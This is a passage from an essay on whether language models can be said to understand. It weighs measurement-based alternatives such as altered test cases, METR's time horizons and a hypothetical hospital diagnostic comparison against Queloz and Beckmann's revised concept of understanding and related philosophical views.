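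Zappa does not claim that a system that passed all five tests would be intelligent in any wider sense, and he has not yet built most of the system he describes. The tests also leave out where the terms get their meaning, because people supply the rules, the sources and the programs. The payroll program could come close to passing if it had a set of rules, some attached programs and a description of what its records cover, although hardly anyone thinks it understands wages. Zappa has defined a dependable store of information, which is useful, but people who ask whether a language model understands a story usually want to know something else.

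### Altered cases and task length

Other researchers leave the word out and report a measurement. A common one is accuracy on altered cases, in which researchers change a familiar question and check whether a model still gets it right. Keller and Eisenmann describe an example from research on whether models can keep track of what other people believe. In a standard puzzle, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so wrongly expects chocolate. GPT-3.5 solved puzzles of this kind. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. In many such cases, GPT-3.5 still answered as though the person had a false belief.

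This is good evidence that the original score overstated what GPT-3.5 could do, but it does not show what the model lacked. In 2025 Pi and colleagues found that many of the errors models made on Ullman's altered puzzles disappeared when the researchers spelled out what the change implied, for example that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. The models had often failed to draw such conclusions, but may still have been able to represent beliefs. Accuracy on altered cases therefore does not show why a model failed, and it covers only the alterations that somebody has thought of.

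METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. Its researchers collect tasks, many of them in software, and estimate how long skilled people need for each one. They then work out how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model that completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours would have a time horizon of two hours. In March 2025 METR put the best model's horizon at about one hour, and the figure has risen steeply since then.

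The time horizon can be measured without deciding whether a model understands or knowing how it works, so it is useful for comparing very different systems and following progress. But a model with a two-hour horizon fails at half of all two-hour tasks, and the figure doesn't show which half. Two models with the same horizon might fail for different reasons, one because it loses track of long tasks and the other because it misreads certain instructions. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular piece of work needs to know more than the horizon.

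### One claim rewritten as several

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two programs that diagnose patients from written notes. It tests both on the same 1,000 cases. It then removes superficial cues from the notes, such as the ward's name and stock phrases that doctors tend to write once they suspect a particular disease, and tests both programs again.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
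| Original notes | 95% | 95% |
| Notes without superficial cues | 60% | 93% |

Program A got 350 fewer cases right without the cues, so there were at least 350 patients whom it had diagnosed correctly only with their help. A member of staff might say that B understands the diseases and A does not. Someone who wanted to avoid the word could replace the claim about B with these:

- B diagnoses 950 of the 1,000 original cases correctly, and 930 after the cues have gone.
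- Doctors do equally well on both versions of the notes, so the notes without cues still contain what a diagnosis needs.
- When an investigator changes a finding that matters, such as blood pressure, B's diagnosis changes as it should in 88 cases out of 100.
- When the investigator changes something irrelevant, such as the patient's job, B's diagnosis stays the same in 97 cases out of 100.
- B's answers about complications and treatment fit its own diagnosis in 92 cases out of 100.
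- When researchers suppress the internal features they have linked to a disease, B stops diagnosing that disease in 45 tests out of 50.
- These results apply to adults with one of 40 common diseases, and to notes written in English.

A critic can repeat each test and dispute any one of these claims without disputing the others. The claims are also more informative than the sentence about understanding. For example, B's diagnosis stays the same after one in eight changes that should alter it, which matters to anyone planning to rely on B.

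The list leaves out whether the word "preeclampsia" refers to the disease for B itself, and whether B experiences anything. These omissions may not matter to the hospital, whose doctors more urgently need to know whether B's performance on the 1,000 patients will carry over to the next one.

### Why the concept may come back

Queloz and Beckmann start from that problem and argue that people who have to rely on AI cannot do without a concept of understanding. They imagine a doctor who has consulted a model about an unusual case and received a surprising diagnosis. She has to decide whether to trust it, and she wants to do so without using any mental vocabulary. Their argument follows her attempts:

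1. She describes the model mathematically, as a function that turns text into probabilities for the next token. The description is correct, but it applies equally to a good diagnosis and a ridiculous one.
2. She calls the diagnosis pattern-matching. Now she has to separate pattern-matching that follows how the disease causes its symptoms from pattern-matching on surface features. This is close to the distinction between understanding a disease and parroting medical language.
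3. She consults the model's score on a diagnostic test, which is 95%. A model that relies on shortcuts could have the same score.
4. She looks for its record on similar patients. But which patients count as similar depends on what disease this patient has, and that is what she is trying to find out.
5. She concludes that only something inside the model that stays the same from case to case could justify trusting it with a new one, so she asks what that would have to be like.

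Each answer the doctor might give matches a philosophical theory of understanding. She might want to know whether the model's diagnosis would change if the causes of the disease changed, which is how causal theories define understanding. She might also want to know whether it handles new variations, whether its answers about the disease fit together, or whether it has found a general rule behind its cases. Queloz and Beckmann call this the *reintroduction argument*, because the doctor has brought the concept back without using the word.

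The argument is strong against people who think "it is all just statistics" settles the matter, because that description doesn't distinguish program A from program B. It also shows why the list of measurements is not quite enough, since they describe past cases and the doctor needs a reason to expect the same of a new one. It is less convincing as a case that she needs a single concept, because she asked several different questions, and a model might do well on some and badly on others.

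The argument is also only about competence. The doctor's problem does not require the model's words to refer to anything for the model itself, so Searle could accept every step.

### A revised concept

Queloz and Beckmann agree that the ordinary concept of understanding does not suit language models. It encourages people to think of understanding as a single thing, in one place, that affects everything a person does with a subject. Someone who can explain a procedure can usually also carry it out and spot mistakes in it. Language models use many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality, and they are more likely to have one of these abilities without the others.

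Queloz and Beckmann compare a model to a jury whose members are replaced each day. Each new panel reads some of the notes that earlier panels left and adds its own. Some jurors have relevant expertise, and others go by how a witness looks. No juror grasps the whole case, but on the last day the jury has to give a single verdict. It would be a mistake to ask which juror understood the case, although the verdict may still be well founded.

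Their revised concept rests on what they call *sound circuitry*. This is a set of internal features, connections and procedures whose structure matches the parts of the subject that matter for the task, closely enough and for the right reasons, so that it would give reliable answers if the model used it properly. A model understands what it is doing in a particular case if four conditions hold:

- *Presence:* the model contains sound circuitry for the task.
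- *Recruitment:* the case activates it.
- *Correct recruitment:* the model applies it to the case in the right way. The taxi model that lost its place on an accurate map failed here.
- *Control:* the circuitry determines the output, and other mechanisms do not outvote it.

A model understands a whole subject to the extent that this happens across a stated range of cases. Queloz and Beckmann also separate the *depth* of a model's understanding, meaning how accurate and general its sound circuitry is, from the *hold* that this understanding has on its behaviour. Patchy results might come from shallow understanding with a firm hold or from deep understanding with a weak one. Shallow understanding calls for more basic training. If the hold is weak, it may be enough to train the model to use the understanding it already has, or to give it more room to reason before it answers.

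There is evidence that a language model can have an ability too weakly for its answers to show it. Queloz and Beckmann report a 2025 study by Rai and colleagues of language models that had to balance parentheses by supplying the right closing brackets. Unreliable mechanisms in the models sometimes overrode reliable ones. When the researchers strengthened the reliable ones, accuracy could rise from about zero to nearly 100%.

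The definition also allows for the parallel mechanisms that researchers have found in models. Different circuitry may produce the output in different cases, and sound circuitry may combine several rules of thumb that are each unreliable alone.

The main practical difficulty is that nobody can inspect the largest models completely. Queloz and Beckmann reply that evidence for each condition can be partial, and that changing a question in relevant and irrelevant ways gives some indication of whether a model meets the conditions. But researchers who avoid the word "understand" already use those tests. Queloz and Beckmann's definition also assumes that researchers have independent grounds for saying what a model's internal states stand for, so it takes for granted, at least for practical purposes, an answer to Harnad's question about reference.

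### Mental words as tools for prediction

Dennett defended mental vocabulary because it predicts what systems do. His standard example was a chess computer. Someone could predict its next move from the voltages in its circuits, which he called the *physical stance*, or from how its program was designed to work, which he called the *design stance*. Both methods are impractical for an opponent at the board, who does much better by assuming that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will do what makes sense, such as moving a threatened queen. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. He held that a system whose behaviour people can reliably predict this way has beliefs and desires, in the only sense in which anything has them.

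Dennett's approach lets researchers check whether mental words are appropriate for a machine. The intentional stance fails quickly with ELIZA, which replies that it is sorry a user is depressed when she has just said that she is not. It works well with a current model on most everyday requests, but it has failed where it would work for people. We would expect a person who correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme to write verses that rhyme, but GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly and its own verses did not rhyme. Mental words can therefore be appropriate for a model in one area and misleading in another.

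The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further. In *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length paper from 2025, they argue that advanced language models have understanding, knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions in the plain senses of those words. They start from what anyone can observe, such as ChatGPT answering questions and making suggestions, and argue that answering a question implies knowing something, knowing implies believing, and acting implies intending. They think philosophers should not start from a low-level description, because "it only predicts tokens" no more rules out a mind than "it is only neurons" does. They leave consciousness out of the argument.

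Freire and colleagues discuss a related claim by Cappelen and Dever, that the impression of talking to an agent soon vanishes with ELIZA but survives with a language model. They reply that a model's accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that a lasting impression may still be mistaken. Better performance could make the illusion stronger. The mechanisms that Queloz and Beckmann describe inside language models are a more serious problem for Cappelen and Dever, whose argument depends on mental abilities occurring together, as they do in people. These mechanisms suggest that in language models they often do not.

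Mitchell, who had written about wishful mnemonics in 2021, did not conclude that researchers should abandon the word "understand". In their 2023 survey, she and her Santa Fe Institute colleague David Krakauer suggested that there may be several kinds of understanding. People are good at building compact causal explanations from little experience, while large statistical models can use more recorded information than any person could take in. Each kind may suit different problems, and they proposed that a science of intelligence should work out which kind suits which problems. On this view, understanding need not resemble the human kind, but "this model understands" means almost nothing until the speaker names the kind.

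### The best reply for avoiding the word

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, traces many disputes about understanding to differences in criteria. Some people look for success at tasks, others for the right internal organisation, and others for a connection to perception and action. He says the same of disputes about "intelligence", and suggests that having a separate term for each facet in ordinary language would make the debates more precise and the conflicts easier to disentangle.

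People who avoid the word can use this to answer the reintroduction argument. They can accept that the doctor has to separate trustworthy outputs from untrustworthy ones, and that every property she asks about appears in some theory of understanding, without accepting that she needs one name for all of them. A single word works for people because the abilities it covers usually occur together, but by Queloz and Beckmann's own account, they often don't in language models. If the doctor hears that a model "understands preeclampsia", she will naturally assume that if it explains the disease well, it can also recognise it in a patient. She is much less likely to assume this if she hears that the model was right in 93% of cases without superficial cues.

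Queloz and Beckmann could answer that their definition rules out the inference, because each claim of understanding must specify a task and a range of cases. But doctors and patients would hear the ordinary word without that restriction, so the people who avoid the word have the better case on this point.

Researchers who avoid the word have a weaker case when they must predict what will happen with the next patient. They can forecast, for instance, that program B will be right about at least 90% of adults with one of the 40 diseases. But to defend the forecast, they have to explain why B's past success should continue, and the obvious explanation is that something in B tracks how those diseases work. Queloz and Beckmann would call that understanding. Both sides could agree on which tests the hospital should run and still disagree about what to tell the doctor.
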